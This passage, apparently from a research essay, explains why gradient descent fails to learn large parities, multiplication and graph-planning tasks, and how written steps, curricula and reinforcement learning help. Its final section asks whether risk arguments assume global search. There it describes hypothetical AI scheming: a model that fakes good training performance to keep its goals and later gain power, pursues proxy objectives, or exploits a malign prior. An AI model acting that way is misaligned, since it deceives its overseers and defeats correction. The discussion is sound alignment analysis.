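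An older example of the same gap comes from Conway's Game of Life, in which a fixed rule turns grid cells on or off according to their neighbours. Springer and Kenyon reported in 2020 that convolutional networks just large enough to predict several steps of the game rarely learned to do so, while networks with many more weights than necessary usually did.

### Parity in transformers

Transformers have particular trouble with the parity of a whole string of bits, even though every bit counts and there is no hidden subset to find. Attention computes averages, so changing one bit in a string of $n$ bits usually changes the result by only about $1/n$, while the parity flips.

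A transformer can nonetheless represent parity. Chiang and Cholak (2022) built a two-layer one by hand in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*. The first layer averages the bits, which gives $k/n$ for a string with $k$ ones, and then uses three ReLU units at each position to mark position $k$. The second layer checks whether the marked position is odd or even. This network was right on every test string, at lengths up to 1,000.

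They then trained transformers with the same number of layers and heads from a random start, and none learned parity under any settings they tried. The hand-built solution is hard to reach partly because it depends on the exact value of the weight that computes $k/n$. If a string contains 500 ones, a 0.2% error in this weight moves the mark from position 500 to 501 and flips the answer. As the weight varies, the loss rises and falls so quickly that its slope doesn't show which way to adjust the weight unless the weight is already almost correct.

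*Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) proves that a one-layer transformer cannot compute parity for all lengths, so two layers is the minimum. It also gives a four-layer construction that avoids the unusual features earlier constructions relied on, such as position codes that depend on the length of the string. These results concern only what a transformer can represent, so they don't solve the training problem.

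Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, show that every transformer that computes parity on long strings is fragile, however one builds it. They use a quantity called average sensitivity, which is the number of bits whose flip would change the answer, averaged over all inputs. It is $n$ for parity, about $\sqrt n$ for a majority vote and 1 for a function that copies the first bit. Now add a tiny random change to all the weights of a transformer with outputs $\pm1$. For long enough inputs, the mean squared change in its output is at least about

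$$\frac{\text{average sensitivity}}{n},$$

apart from a correction that shrinks exponentially with the transformer's width. For parity this ratio is 1, and a network that always outputs zero has a mean squared error of exactly that size. For majority and the first bit, the ratio goes to zero as $n$ grows.

The fragility comes from layer normalization, which rescales the numbers at each position to a standard size. To compute parity, a transformer has to magnify differences of about $1/n$ until they determine the answer, and a small change in the weights alters the differences being magnified. Solutions for parity therefore lie at the bottom of very steep, narrow holes in the loss surface.

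Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits and found that the steepness of the loss around the solution rose with length for parity but hardly changed for the simpler functions. On 25-bit strings, the loss dropped suddenly just as the steepness jumped. These measurements come only from runs that succeeded, so training can sometimes find such a steep solution at moderate lengths. The theorem describes the loss surface in the limit of long inputs and does not show how often training will find a solution. It covers transformers that read the whole input at once, whereas most language models read from left to right.

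A steep solution also tends to generalise poorly. In *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026) derive a bound on the error on new inputs that gets worse as the parities making up the target involve more bits. The bound assumes a learner that fits the examples perfectly, with weights at least as small and a minimum at least as flat as those of a solution they construct by hand. It does not settle whether gradient descent behaves like that learner on a large parity.

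### Finding a path in a graph

Training appears to go well on a planning task that Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*. The task uses a star-shaped graph, in which several separate paths lead outwards from a central node and the goal is the last node on one of them. The model receives all the connections in random order, along with the start and the goal, and has to write down the path between them. The only real decision is which path to take, and a simple way to make it is to trace the connections back from the goal to the centre.

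Transformers trained on 200,000 such graphs fitted them perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, they chose a path at random, so with five paths they were right about 20% of the time. GPT-2 Large, a pretrained model, failed in the same way after fine-tuning, as did Mamba, which has a different architecture.

The failure arises from the standard way of training language models, in which the model learns to predict each token from the *correct* earlier tokens, even if it would have got those wrong itself. Given the correct previous node, the model can find the next one by looking up a single connection. This shortcut works for every node except the first one after the centre. To test whether the trained models had learned the shortcut, Bachmann and Nagarajan started them on a random path. The models followed it to its end almost every time, regardless of the goal.

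After the model has learned the shortcut, only the first node still provides feedback on planning. To predict it correctly, the model must trace back the whole path, and a procedure with one wrong step is no better than a guess. Parity is hard to learn because of the same lack of partial credit. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove, under strong assumptions about the learner, that finding the right procedure then takes time exponential in the length of the path. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) argues that the remaining problem is at least as hard as learning a full parity.

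Two changes to the training support their account. Even small models trained from scratch learned the task when they had to write the path backwards from the goal, where each node follows from the previous one. When the researchers hid the correct earlier nodes during training, some models learned to plan on the easier graphs, but in most cases the models could no longer fit even the training data.

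In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) repeated the experiment with new graphs at every step, which rules out memorisation. Standard training still failed, even on graphs with only nine nodes. But several small changes made the task learnable while still using next-token prediction. One was to randomly hide or replace some earlier nodes. Another was to list each path's connections in order, though still mixed with those of other paths.

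Frydenlund concludes that the shortcut isn't the only cause of the failure, and that models can learn the task even if they also learn the shortcut. They need feedback on parts of the tracing procedure, such as finding a node two or three connections away. Frydenlund also disputes the broader claim that next-token prediction is unsuited to planning, because a failure that disappears after such minor changes is weak evidence for it. But the fixes worked less well as the number and length of the paths grew, so they don't show that planning is easy to learn.

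Training the model to predict several tokens ahead also helps. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) confirms that ordinary training fails on graphs with two paths of five nodes and reports that multi-token training succeeds. However, *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) found that three earlier methods of this kind made models noticeably worse at predicting the next token.

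### Bad conditioning

Training can also be extremely slow on a task with no hidden structure and no misleading shortcut. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave a network 100 successive values of a curve made of straight pieces and asked where it bends and by how much. The answer is a simple formula. For values $f(t)$, the quantity

$$f(t-1)-2f(t)+f(t+1)$$

is zero wherever the curve is straight and equals the change in slope at a bend.

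A single linear layer can compute this, and its loss surface is a bowl with no bad local minima. But training left large errors at the bends for a very long time, because the bowl curves much more sharply in some directions than in others. The step size has to be small enough for the most sharply curved direction, so progress along the flattest one is very slow. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that the ratio of these two curvatures, called the *condition number*, here grows at least as fast as $n^{3.5}$ for $n$ values, and that the number of steps grows with it. For $n=100$, training takes on the order of ten million steps.

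A convolutional layer, which applies the same three-number filter at every point, reduces the growth to about $n^3$. Rescaling the inputs to that layer so that all directions are equally steep almost entirely removes the dependence on $n$. A deeper network without these changes still blurred the bends, even though it could represent more functions.

### Which causes have proofs

These experiments, together with the earlier results on parity, point to four causes of failure, which often occur together.

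| Cause | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Flat gradients | large hidden parities | proved |
| Noisy gradients | three or more line images | weak signal proved for a simplified version, noise measured |
| A partial solution that traps training | multiplication, star-shaped graphs | mainly experiments |
| Bad conditioning | bends in a curve | proved for a linear layer |

Flat and noisy gradients are closely related, since noise matters most when the signal is weak. More data can average out noise, but it can't help if the exact gradient is zero. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give an example of a flat gradient, in which the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, rounded down to one of 56 known levels. A small change in the weights almost never changes the rounded value, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere. Replacing the sharp steps with smooth ones made training slow and unreliable.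 A different update rule, which also makes small local changes but doesn't follow the gradient, solved the problem efficiently, which shows that the obstacle was the gradient rather than local search in general.

Theory is weakest for cases where training gets stuck at a partial solution. In both examples, the model quickly learns the easy tokens, and the remaining loss comes from tokens that give it little usable feedback. A partial solution may therefore itself be a flat region that training reaches only after some early success. An argument with strong assumptions supports this view for star-shaped graphs, while the evidence for multiplication consists of loss curves and fixes that work.

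Parity in transformers is hard to place in the table. Hahn and Rofin prove that its solutions lie in steep, narrow minima of the loss, but a gentle slope could still lead to such a minimum. So far, only experiments show that training fails.

### What current models can do

Most of these experiments used small networks trained on a single task, and there is little evidence about large models. Bai and colleagues cite tests from 2024 in which GPT-4 and Llama 3.2 90B failed to multiply four-digit numbers, and they note that newer commercial models that succeed may be using tools. Satariyan and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that multi-digit multiplication "remains brittle even for frontier models", but the papers they cite for this are from 2019 and 2025. Neither source measures how well the frontier models of late 2026 multiply in a single pass, without written steps.

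These limits have little practical effect when a model can use tools. A frontier model that can run code can multiply numbers of any ordinary size with one line of Python, and can count the ones in a string or search a graph with a short program. Writing out steps also helps much smaller models. The same 4.8-million-weight transformer that got 1% of products right without spaces or written steps got 100% right after 13,000 training steps when it wrote out its working.

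## What turns an unlearnable task into a learnable one?

Including the intermediate steps in the training data raised a small transformer's accuracy on multiplication from 1% to 100%, and similar changes to the data make large parities learnable. These changes work by adding targets or inputs that let gradient descent reduce the loss by learning part of the solution, which the final label alone does not allow.

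### Two bits at a time

Suppose that a parity covers eight bits hidden among 64. There are about 4.4 billion sets of eight, with no credit for a near miss. Now multiply the hidden bits in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, and continue until one value is left. For one particular input, the values might be:

| Stage | Values |
|---|---|
| Hidden bits | −1, +1, −1, −1, +1, +1, −1, +1 |
| Products of two | −1, +1, +1, −1 |
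| Products of four | −1, −1 |
| Product of all eight | +1 |

Each of the seven products is a parity of only two earlier values. If the training data contain all seven as separate targets, the learner can search for one pair at a time. Each product has at most 2,415 possible pairs, so there are fewer than 17,000 candidates in total. The loss also falls as soon as the network gets any one product right.

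Finding only one bit of a two-bit parity still doesn't reduce the loss. But the computation needed to search for two bits grows roughly as $n^2$, which is feasible, whereas searching for all eight at once grows as $n^8$.

### Changing the inputs

With uniform inputs, no single bit is correlated with the label of a parity of two or more bits, but other input distributions can create such a correlation. *Learning Parities with Neural Networks* (Daniely and Malach, 2020) uses a mixture in which half of the examples are uniform. In the other half, the $k$ relevant bits are all $+1$ or all $-1$, and the remaining bits are still random. If $k$ is odd, the product of $k$ equal bits is the same as each of them, so over the whole mixture the label matches each relevant bit 75% of the time and each irrelevant bit 50% of the time.

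In some of the hidden units, a single gradient step then makes the weights on the relevant bits much larger than the others. These units respond to the sum of the relevant bits, so later steps only need to adjust the output weights to turn this sum into a parity. Daniely and Malach prove that a network with one hidden layer learns the parity this way, even on the uniform half of the data. A linear classifier on fixed features would need exponentially many features or exponentially large weights.

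The theorem requires $k \geq 7$ hidden bits and an input length on the order of $k^{10}$ or more. For seven bits, that is about 280 million if the unspecified constant is 1. Daniely and Malach acknowledge that their input distribution isn't typical. The hidden set can be identified from the inputs alone, because two hidden bits agree 75% of the time and any other pair agrees only half the time.

Sparse inputs, in which most bits have the same value, make parity easier to learn, and choosing them doesn't require knowing which bits are relevant. Suppose the label is the parity of 20 bits among 100, and each bit is $-1$ with probability 5%. If a bit is relevant, the label is $+1$ about 57% of the time when that bit is $+1$, but only 43% of the time when it is $-1$. If the bit is irrelevant, the label is $+1$ about 56% of the time either way. Around 10,000 examples are enough to see the difference,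 whereas searching over all sets of 20 bits would involve more than $10^{20}$ candidates.

In *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi, 2023), the data mix sparse and dense inputs, and a curriculum presents the sparse ones first. For sufficiently large parities, a two-layer ReLU network trained in this order learns the target in too few steps for any fully connected network to learn it from the same mixture in random order. The proof doesn't show that random-order training would fail with more steps.

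### Training on written steps

Language models often write out intermediate steps before an answer, a practice known as chain of thought, and training data can include such steps. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) gave the first proof that including them makes an otherwise unlearnable task learnable for a neural network. The task is to compute the parity of half the input bits, and the steps are the pairwise products described above. A recurrent network (one that reads its input one token at a time) learns the parity in a polynomial number of updates when trained with the steps, whereas full gradient descent without them needs exponentially many.

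As in standard language-model training, the network learns each step from the correct earlier ones, so its errors could accumulate when it later works from its own steps. But the final answer can be wrong only if some step is wrong, so its error rate is at most the sum of the steps' error rates. If each of 31 steps is wrong 0.1% of the time, the final answer is wrong at most 3.1% of the time.

Wies and colleagues also trained transformers the size of BERT-base, an early language model, on inputs of 8 to 256 bits. At 32 bits, the transformer easily learned the parity with written steps, but without them it learned nothing in more than two million training steps.

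Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, prove a similar result for a simplified one-layer transformer, in which it is easy to see how the gradient finds the right pairs. To write a step, the model averages earlier values with adjustable attention weights and then applies a fixed function $\phi$. If all the attention is on two bits $a$ and $b$, the average is $0$ when they differ and $\pm1$ when they are equal. The function satisfies $\phi(0)=-1$ and $\phi(\pm1)=1$, so

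$$\phi\Big(\frac{a+b}{2}\Big)=ab.$$

Training only has to direct attention to the right pair. At the start, the model attends equally to all earlier positions. The gradient for step $m$ then contains, for each pair of earlier positions $i$ and $j$, the average of $x_m x_i x_j$ over the training examples, where $x_m$ is the correct value of the step. If $x_m=x_ix_j$, this product is 1 in every example. For almost every other pair, it averages to roughly zero, apart from sampling noise. With slightly more than $d^2$ examples of $d$ bits, the signal exceeds the noise for every step at once, and a single large gradient update moves nearly all the attention to the right pairs.

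Kim and Suzuki also consider a model that generates its own steps during training, although the loss still compares each step with the correct value. This model has to learn the tree from the bottom up, because it can't learn a product of four bits while the products of two are still wrong. In the proof, training takes $\log_2 k$ updates, one per level of the tree, which is five for 32 hidden bits. To keep errors from spreading, the proof also requires a filter that sets a step to zero if the steps below it are still uninformative, and it requires rounding the attention weights to whole numbers after each update.

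In experiments with 100,000 examples of 64 bits each, with 32 bits relevant to the label, training on the final label alone failed completely. Training on correct intermediate steps succeeded, as did training on steps the model generated itself when the filter was used. Without the filter, the model learned some of the lower steps but never did better than guessing on the final label.

Two other analyses reach similar conclusions about transformers. *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (2024) shows that written steps exponentially reduce the number of examples needed if each new token depends on exactly one earlier token. Lintilhac and Shaikh derive a favourable error bound for parities of a whole string when the model writes out steps, and a much weaker bound when it doesn't.

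The principle extends beyond parity. Wies and colleagues prove that a network can learn any function that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time, if the training data include enough intermediate results. Such a function has a circuit of polynomial size, and the intermediate results are the outputs of its logic gates, each of which depends on only a few earlier values. The theorem covers even pseudorandom functions, which no efficient algorithm can learn from inputs and outputs alone. This doesn't threaten encryption, because an attacker sees only the circuit's output, not the value at every gate. Wies and colleagues leave open whether a few intermediate labels would help as much as one for every step.

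### Reinforcement learning after next-token training

Worked solutions are often rare in real training data. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) studied this situation in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, using the task of computing the parity of all the bits in a string. A share $p$ of the training examples shows the running products $x_1$, $x_1x_2$, $x_1x_2x_3$ and so on, up to the final answer. The rest give only the answer.

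The researchers first trained transformers to predict the next token. With 50 bits and $p=0.25$, the models were still at chance after about ten million sequences. They then switched to reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own answers, a reward scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Accuracy rose to 100% after very few additional sequences, and the typical answer grew from one token to 50. In most of their experiments, rewarding the correct final answer was enough.

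The models had learned the worked solutions before reinforcement learning began, but they rarely used them. After next-token training, a model reproduces the proportions in its data. It writes a long, correct answer with probability $p$. Otherwise it gives a short answer, which is a guess, because it hasn't learned to compute the parity in one step. If one samples answers according to the model's probabilities, the accuracy is

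$$p+\frac{1-p}{2}=\frac{1+p}{2},$$

or 62.5% for $p=0.25$.

The reported accuracy of 50% came from greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. Every long answer starts with $x_1$, and so do half of the short ones, so the model writes $x_1$ first. It then has to continue or stop. Long answers account for a share $p$ of all answers, and short answers that happen to equal $x_1$ account for $(1-p)/2$. Greedy decoding therefore continues only if

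$$p>\frac{1-p}{2},\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p>\frac13 .$$

With $p=0.25$, the model writes $x_1$ and stops, and $x_1$ equals the parity half the time. In experiments with 25 bits, the accuracy of trained transformers changed at about this threshold.

Reinforcement learning raises $p$ because long answers are right more often. Consider an algorithm that keeps only the correct answers and trains on them. It keeps all the long answers but only half of the short ones, so the new share of long answers is

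$$p'=\frac{2p}{1+p}.$$

Each round doubles the odds of a long answer. Starting from $p=0.25$, one round gives 0.4, which is above the threshold. Starting from $p=0.01$, it takes six rounds to pass it. Answers get longer even though the reward has no term for length.

Tsilivis and colleagues prove that the whole procedure learns parity in polynomial time as long as $p$ isn't exponentially small in the number of bits. The proof replaces the transformer with a series of linear predictors, one for each output position, and uses a reward that checks every step. In more realistic experiments, the researchers fine-tuned a three-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2 on school mathematics problems, with worked solutions in only 5% of the examples. During reinforcement learning, it quickly caught up with a model that had seen a worked solution for every problem. It then kept improving, with answers unlike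 those in the fine-tuning data. The researchers think these answers came from its original training.

Reinforcement learning can only increase the use of steps that the model can already carry out some of the time. In the parity experiments, starting it too early could make answers longer without making them more accurate. In the experiments on multiplying seven-digit numbers, 10% of the examples showed the working. The model didn't learn the working from next-token training in any of three runs, and reinforcement learning couldn't make up for that.

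### Withdrawing the steps

A model that has learned to solve a task by writing out the steps can also learn to solve it without them, as in the multiplication experiment, where training gradually removed the written steps. Two papers from 2026 prove that this is possible for parity.

Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, first train a model to write running products of the hidden bits. Once the model can write them all, they remove the first product, so the model has to write the second immediately after the input. At each later stage, the first value it writes has to cover one more hidden bit. The model already computes the product of the other bits at that position, so it has only one new bit to find. After $k$ stages, it outputs the parity of all $k$ bits directly and is correct on every possible input.

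The model in the proof is a one-layer transformer with linear attention and a fixed zigzag function that turns a count into a parity. For inputs of $d$ bits, each stage takes on the order of $d$ gradient steps and $d^3$ examples, ignoring logarithmic factors.

In *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) remove a whole level of the tree of pairwise products at a time, which takes $\log_2 k$ stages instead of $k$. Each level moves into its own layer of the network. They tested this with four layers on 16 bits hidden among 30, where there are about 145 million ways to choose the 16. The loss jumped whenever training removed a level and then quickly fell back to almost zero, and the final model was right on all the validation examples.

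This proof builds a lot into the network. Fixed gates switch each layer on only at the positions for its own level, a mask controls which positions can attend to which, and rounding keeps the finished layers from changing. The gates and the mask encode the shape of the tree but not the hidden set, so training still has to find the right bits. An ordinary transformer would also have to learn the order of the computation.

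Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues also trained more standard transformers to keep a running total modulo $n$ for 15 to 25 steps. Training on the final total alone failed. Training with written steps worked, and after the steps were removed, the model often still gave the right total immediately. But on inputs from a different distribution, these models did much worse than models that wrote out the steps, and their accuracy fell as training removed more steps. The researchers believe real models lose accuracy mainly because they have to learn the function that turns counts into parities, which is fixed in the proof.

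The order of the stages may not be essential. In another experiment, an ordinary two-layer ReLU network had to learn the parity of 12 bits among 25, with 10% of the labels wrong, and received the running products as extra inputs. It learned to compute the parity without these hints whether training removed them one at a time or mixed all the stages in random order. It failed when trained without any hints, although it could clearly represent the solution.

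### Where the help comes from

Most of these remedies supply information that the final labels don't provide in a usable form. To write down the pairwise products for a hidden parity, a person must already know which bits belong to the set. The products then reveal the set a pair at a time. Training on them teaches a network something its teacher already knows, but it doesn't enable gradient descent to discover an unknown parity by itself. The same is true of the inputs that Daniely and Malach use, since generating them requires knowing the hidden set.

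When the parity covers all the bits, the intermediate steps supply a procedure that anyone can write down without first solving a hard search problem, because there is no hidden subset of bits to find. Long multiplication is similar, as are many practical tasks for which people have already worked out a method.

Sparse inputs don't tell the learner which bits are in the parity or give it a procedure for computing the label, but they do require a source that can label sparse inputs. Having such a source is a weaker form of being able to choose the inputs. A learner that could choose any input could find any hidden parity with $n+1$ queries, by starting from one input and flipping each bit in turn to see whether the label changes.

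Reinforcement learning on final answers adds little information in the parity experiments, because the reward depends only on whether the answer equals the parity, which the training labels already provided. The model learned the procedure for computing parity from the worked examples, and reinforcement learning made the model use it.

### Missing, wrong and inconsistent steps

If the share $p$ of worked examples is exponentially small, a model may never see one. At $p=2^{-50}$, next-token training would need about $10^{15}$ sequences to include one. Reinforcement learning would then have to find correct steps by chance. In *Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning*, Bu, Huang and colleagues (2026) calculate the probability that a model writes a correct chain for $k$ hidden bits among $d$ if it knows how to combine bits but picks each position at random.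 It is about $d^{-(k+1)}$, which is $10^{-22}$ for ten bits among 100.

Bu and colleagues prove that either of two curricula reduces this cost from exponential to polynomial. In the first, the model practises on parities of the first hidden bit, then the first two, then the first three, before moving to longer ones. In the second, the model is shown the beginning of a solution and completes the rest, with shorter hints as it improves. Either way, it has to guess only roughly one new position at a time. But both curricula again depend on someone who knows the hidden set.

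*RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (Amani, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea by giving a model hints on a chain of 16 small parities. A random answer in the right format is correct with probability $2^{-16}$, or about one in 65,000. The 1,024 worked solutions available were too few for a version of Llama 3.2 with one billion weights to learn the task by imitation. Reinforcement learning after imitation earned only the small reward for correct formatting. The researchers then showed the model almost all of a solution and let it complete the rest. When only the last step is missing, a guess is right about half the time. They hid more as the model succeeded, and it learned the whole task in fewer than 700 iterations. The method did not help models whose earlier training had already covered most of the problem types.

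Wrong steps in the training data do more damage than wrong labels. Yin, Banerjee and Singh (2025) prove in *Data Shifts Hurt CoT* that Kim and Suzuki's method tolerates incorrect written steps in only a share of examples on the order of $1/k$. By contrast, the earlier experiments with three-bit parities succeeded with 49% of the final labels wrong. Their proof applies to training with a single large update, and a method that used many small updates might tolerate more errors.

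Yin and colleagues also found that biased inputs and written steps can interfere with each other. A one-layer transformer learns the parity without steps if the relevant bits are all equal in some examples. But in those examples every product of two relevant bits is $+1$, so a written step doesn't show which two bits were multiplied. Training with steps works less well as these examples become more common, and it fails if all the examples are like this.

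Even correct steps may not make a task learnable if they come from different sources. In *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (Joshi, Magen and colleagues, 2026), two sources always reach the same correct answer by different valid steps, and each covers a different part of the inputs. Steps from either source alone would make the task easy to learn. Under a lattice assumption similar to those behind the earlier hardness results, no efficient algorithm given steps from both can do noticeably better than chance, even if every example is labeled with its source. The learner can imitate each source, but each imitation is reliable only on the inputs its source covered, and working out which inputs those are can be as hard as breaking a code. An efficient algorithm exists if the learner can request steps from a particular source as it learns.

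A model can also discover steps without seeing any demonstrations, if some of its problems are easy enough to solve by luck. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) study a single-layer linear transformer that has to follow a path through a graph and receives a reward only for the correct final node. They prove that if enough of the training problems are short, the model learns to move along the path one node at a time, and that this method also works on longer paths than those in training. As the share of short problems approaches zero, learning becomes infeasible.

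## Do risk arguments assume that training searches globally?

Many arguments about the dangers of advanced AI assume that strong optimization finds the highest-scoring option, however strange. Gradient descent doesn't find that option when trained on a large parity function, so some of these arguments might fail if training is only a local search. Most of the well-known ones still hold, at least in part. Some concern the search that the finished system carries out, and others assume only that training can reach a solution through small improvements.

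### Edge instantiation

Edge instantiation is the hypothesis that the highest-scoring way to meet a stated goal tends to be an extreme one that whoever set the goal would reject. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates it in *Edge instantiation* with Bill Hibbard's proposal to give AIs the goal of making people smile, which they could learn from pictures of smiling people. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful enough AI would fill all the space it could reach with microscopic smiling faces.

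The faces are microscopic because the goal doesn't specify their size and smaller faces use less material. If the AI has an amount $M$ of material and each face takes an amount $s$, it can make $M/s$ faces. When the score is the number of faces, the best $s$ is therefore the smallest possible one. Yudkowsky credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the general observation that maximizing some aspects of a solution tends to push the unconstrained aspects to extreme values. Ambiguity alone would be less of a problem, because an AI that chose at random among all the things that count as smiles might choose an ordinary one.

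Yudkowsky also argues that simple patches fail. Suppose an agent has to fill a cauldron, and its score rises with the amount of water, so it floods the building. If its designers forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms, it can build other agents to move the rest. If they give a score of 1 for at least four buckets and 0 otherwise, the agent can still raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99% by having many helpers refill the cauldron. The result can be extreme even if only one stage of the agent's reasoning favours the highest-scoring option.

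The argument takes as given an agent that has a goal and compares plans, so the failure of gradient descent on parity doesn't directly affect it, although the agent's own search may have limits too. That search doesn't always have to be global. In the example of the faces, $M/s$ rises whenever $s$ falls, so an agent that could only make small changes to its plan would also end up making the smallest faces it could. It would need a stronger search only to get past an obstacle, for example if it had to invent a way to make microscopic faces and a partial invention was useless.

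### Training as a search for optimizers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) treats training itself as the search. It calls a trained network a *mesa-optimizer* if the network runs a search of its own, for example by scoring possible plans against an internal objective. That objective can differ from the one used in training. An agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red may learn to seek out red things, which works in training but fails in a maze with blue doors.

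A simple model in the same paper suggests why training might produce an optimizer at all. Suppose that the environment contains $N$ kinds of situation, each requiring different behaviour, and that training can apply a total amount $P$ of optimization. It can tune the behaviour for each situation separately, which divides the effort by $N$. Or it can build a planner that contributes $x$ in every situation, at a one-time cost of $f(x)$. Each situation then receives

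$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x .$$

If a planner requires $c$ per unit of $x$, so that $f(x)=cx$, this equals $P/N+(1-c/N)\,x$, which increases with $x$ whenever $N>c$. Building a planner is therefore the best use of training in a varied enough environment.

The model assumes that training chooses the best $x$, and this is the step that needs a strong search. Hubinger and colleagues themselves argue that, because nearly all training methods are local, a mesa-optimizer has to be *reachable*, meaning that performance must improve along almost the whole path to it. They add that a search procedure might not help until much of it is in place. In the model, this difficulty belongs in the cost $f$. If half a planner did not improve performance at all, $c$ could be as large as the cost of finding a big parity, and no realistic $N$ would exceed it.

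Even a partial ability to plan may well be useful. Looking one move ahead helps in many games, and looking two moves ahead is usually better. In the experiments with star-shaped graphs, transformers learned to trace a whole path when they were also trained to find nodes two or three connections away. The risk argument therefore needs to assume only that training can reach a full planner through a series of useful partial ones, which is a much weaker assumption than that training searches globally.

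The concern that a mesa-optimizer would have the wrong objective doesn't assume a global search either, and a local search may make the problem worse. A local search adjusts each part of a network to suit the current state of the others, so parts that are useful on their own tend to develop before parts that are useful only in combination. A system that pursues a proxy, such as red things, has to model how its actions affect the proxy, and pursuing the real objective may also require it to model how the proxy relates to that objective. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect systems to become good at pursuing proxies first, and to become aligned later, if at all. They describe this argument as informal. A global search would not need to pass through the proxy stage.

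### Would gradient descent find a schemer?

A more extreme possibility is a model that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) calls such a model a schemer. He estimates about a 25% chance of getting one if developers use standard methods and long, varied real-world tasks to train a model that is goal-directed, aware of its situation and somewhat above human level.

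A schemer needs goals that extend beyond the current training episode, and Carlsmith distinguishes two ways such goals could arise, one of which is by accident. A model rewarded for collecting gold coins might come to want coins without any time limit, because its training so far hasn't distinguished this from wanting coins now. Once the model understands how training works, it may reason that it should do what training rewards for now, so that training doesn't change its goal. Gradient descent only has to produce a goal that goes together with reward, and the model's own reasoning then leads it to scheme, so training never has to search for a schemer. Carlsmith considers it one of the weaker parts of the usual story that such an ambitious goal would appear, since training doesn't reward a model for caring about anything beyond the episode.

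The other way is for gradient descent to turn a model into a schemer *because* scheming earns more reward. This is much harder for the search, because each small step towards scheming would have to raise the reward. Slightly extending a goal's time horizon might produce no scheming and so no extra reward, and removing the time limit may not be a small change to the weights. Carlsmith compares this to turning a man who mainly wants to spend time with his family into someone devoted to the far future by slightly adjusting his synapses. If scheming raises the reward only when the model has a long-term goal, knowledge of the training process and the reasoning that connects them, it resembles a parity of those parts.

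Carlsmith calls this a relatively strong objection but doesn't rely on it. People have poor intuitions about what small steps can achieve in a space with billions of dimensions, and he gives the mistaken belief that eyes couldn't evolve as an example.

If small steps can reach a schemer, the question is whether another high-reward model is closer. Many long-term goals would motivate scheming, so one of them is probably near the model's current goal. Carlsmith compares this to a neighbourhood with ten Mexican restaurants and a hundred Chinese ones, where the nearest restaurant is probably Chinese. But earlier training has moved the model towards the behaviour that earns reward. And if the model is a messy collection of habits rather than a planner with a replaceable goal, turning it into a schemer takes more changes than correcting it slightly. Both sides of this debate assume a local search,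 because they disagree about which solution is nearest.

Some arguments about scheming ignore the path training takes and compare finished models by properties such as simplicity and speed. Carlsmith points out that the path wouldn't matter if gradient descent always reached the kind of model it favours. These arguments therefore come closest to assuming that training searches globally.

### The malign prior

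One argument depends on a global search because it concerns Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that considers every possible computer program. The method gives each program a weight that halves with every additional bit of length, and bases its predictions on the programs that match the data so far. Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* develops an argument by Paul Christiano that these predictions could be dangerous. Some short programs simulate entire universes, whose inhabitants might work out that someone is using the simulation's output to make predictions. They could make the output match the data for a long time and then change it to influence whoever relies on the predictions.

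Researchers disagree about whether this is a real flaw. One objection is that if ideal reasoning concludes that we may be in a simulation whose creators will interfere, we should also take that possibility seriously rather than treat it as an attack. *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* describes this objection and then partly withdraws it.

Solomonoff induction includes every program, so no search has to find the malign ones. But nobody can run it exactly, so in practice some feasible search would have to come across such a program. In *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, a sceptic objects that the inhabitants would need to understand the prior well enough to control it while using less computation than the prior requires. A respondent argues that such gaps are common because algorithms for the same problem differ greatly in efficiency, but agrees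 that a malign program has to use a more efficient algorithm than the search that contains it.

The argument doesn't apply to gradient descent without further assumptions. A network that simulates a universe would presumably predict nothing useful until the simulation was almost complete, so training would have no gradient to follow toward it. A network can acquire bad goals in simpler ways, but anyone arguing that it will has to describe a path by which training could produce them, as Hubinger and colleagues and Carlsmith try to do.

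### Two arguments about what training selects

In *The “Backchaining to Local Search” Technique in AI Alignment*, Shimi recommends testing any predicted failure by trying to describe how local search could produce it. In his example, a system is scored on how long its camera sees Tom smiling, and it could put a photograph of Tom in front of the camera. Shimi argues that this behaviour is probably a local minimum of the loss, since small changes to it would make the score worse, and that it is much easier than keeping someone happy. He concludes that such failures should be common. If nobody can describe how local search would reach a predicted failure, the failure may require a different kind of learning algorithm, or people may have overlooked a way to reach it.

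The results on parity suggest that training reaches a failure only if a slope leads to it, even when the failure is a local minimum. Weights that compute a large parity are also a minimum of the loss, but training doesn't reach them. There may be such a slope in the photograph example, because holding the photograph up briefly already earns some reward. If the system had to find a printer, print the photograph and mount it before earning anything, it would have to discover the whole sequence by chance.

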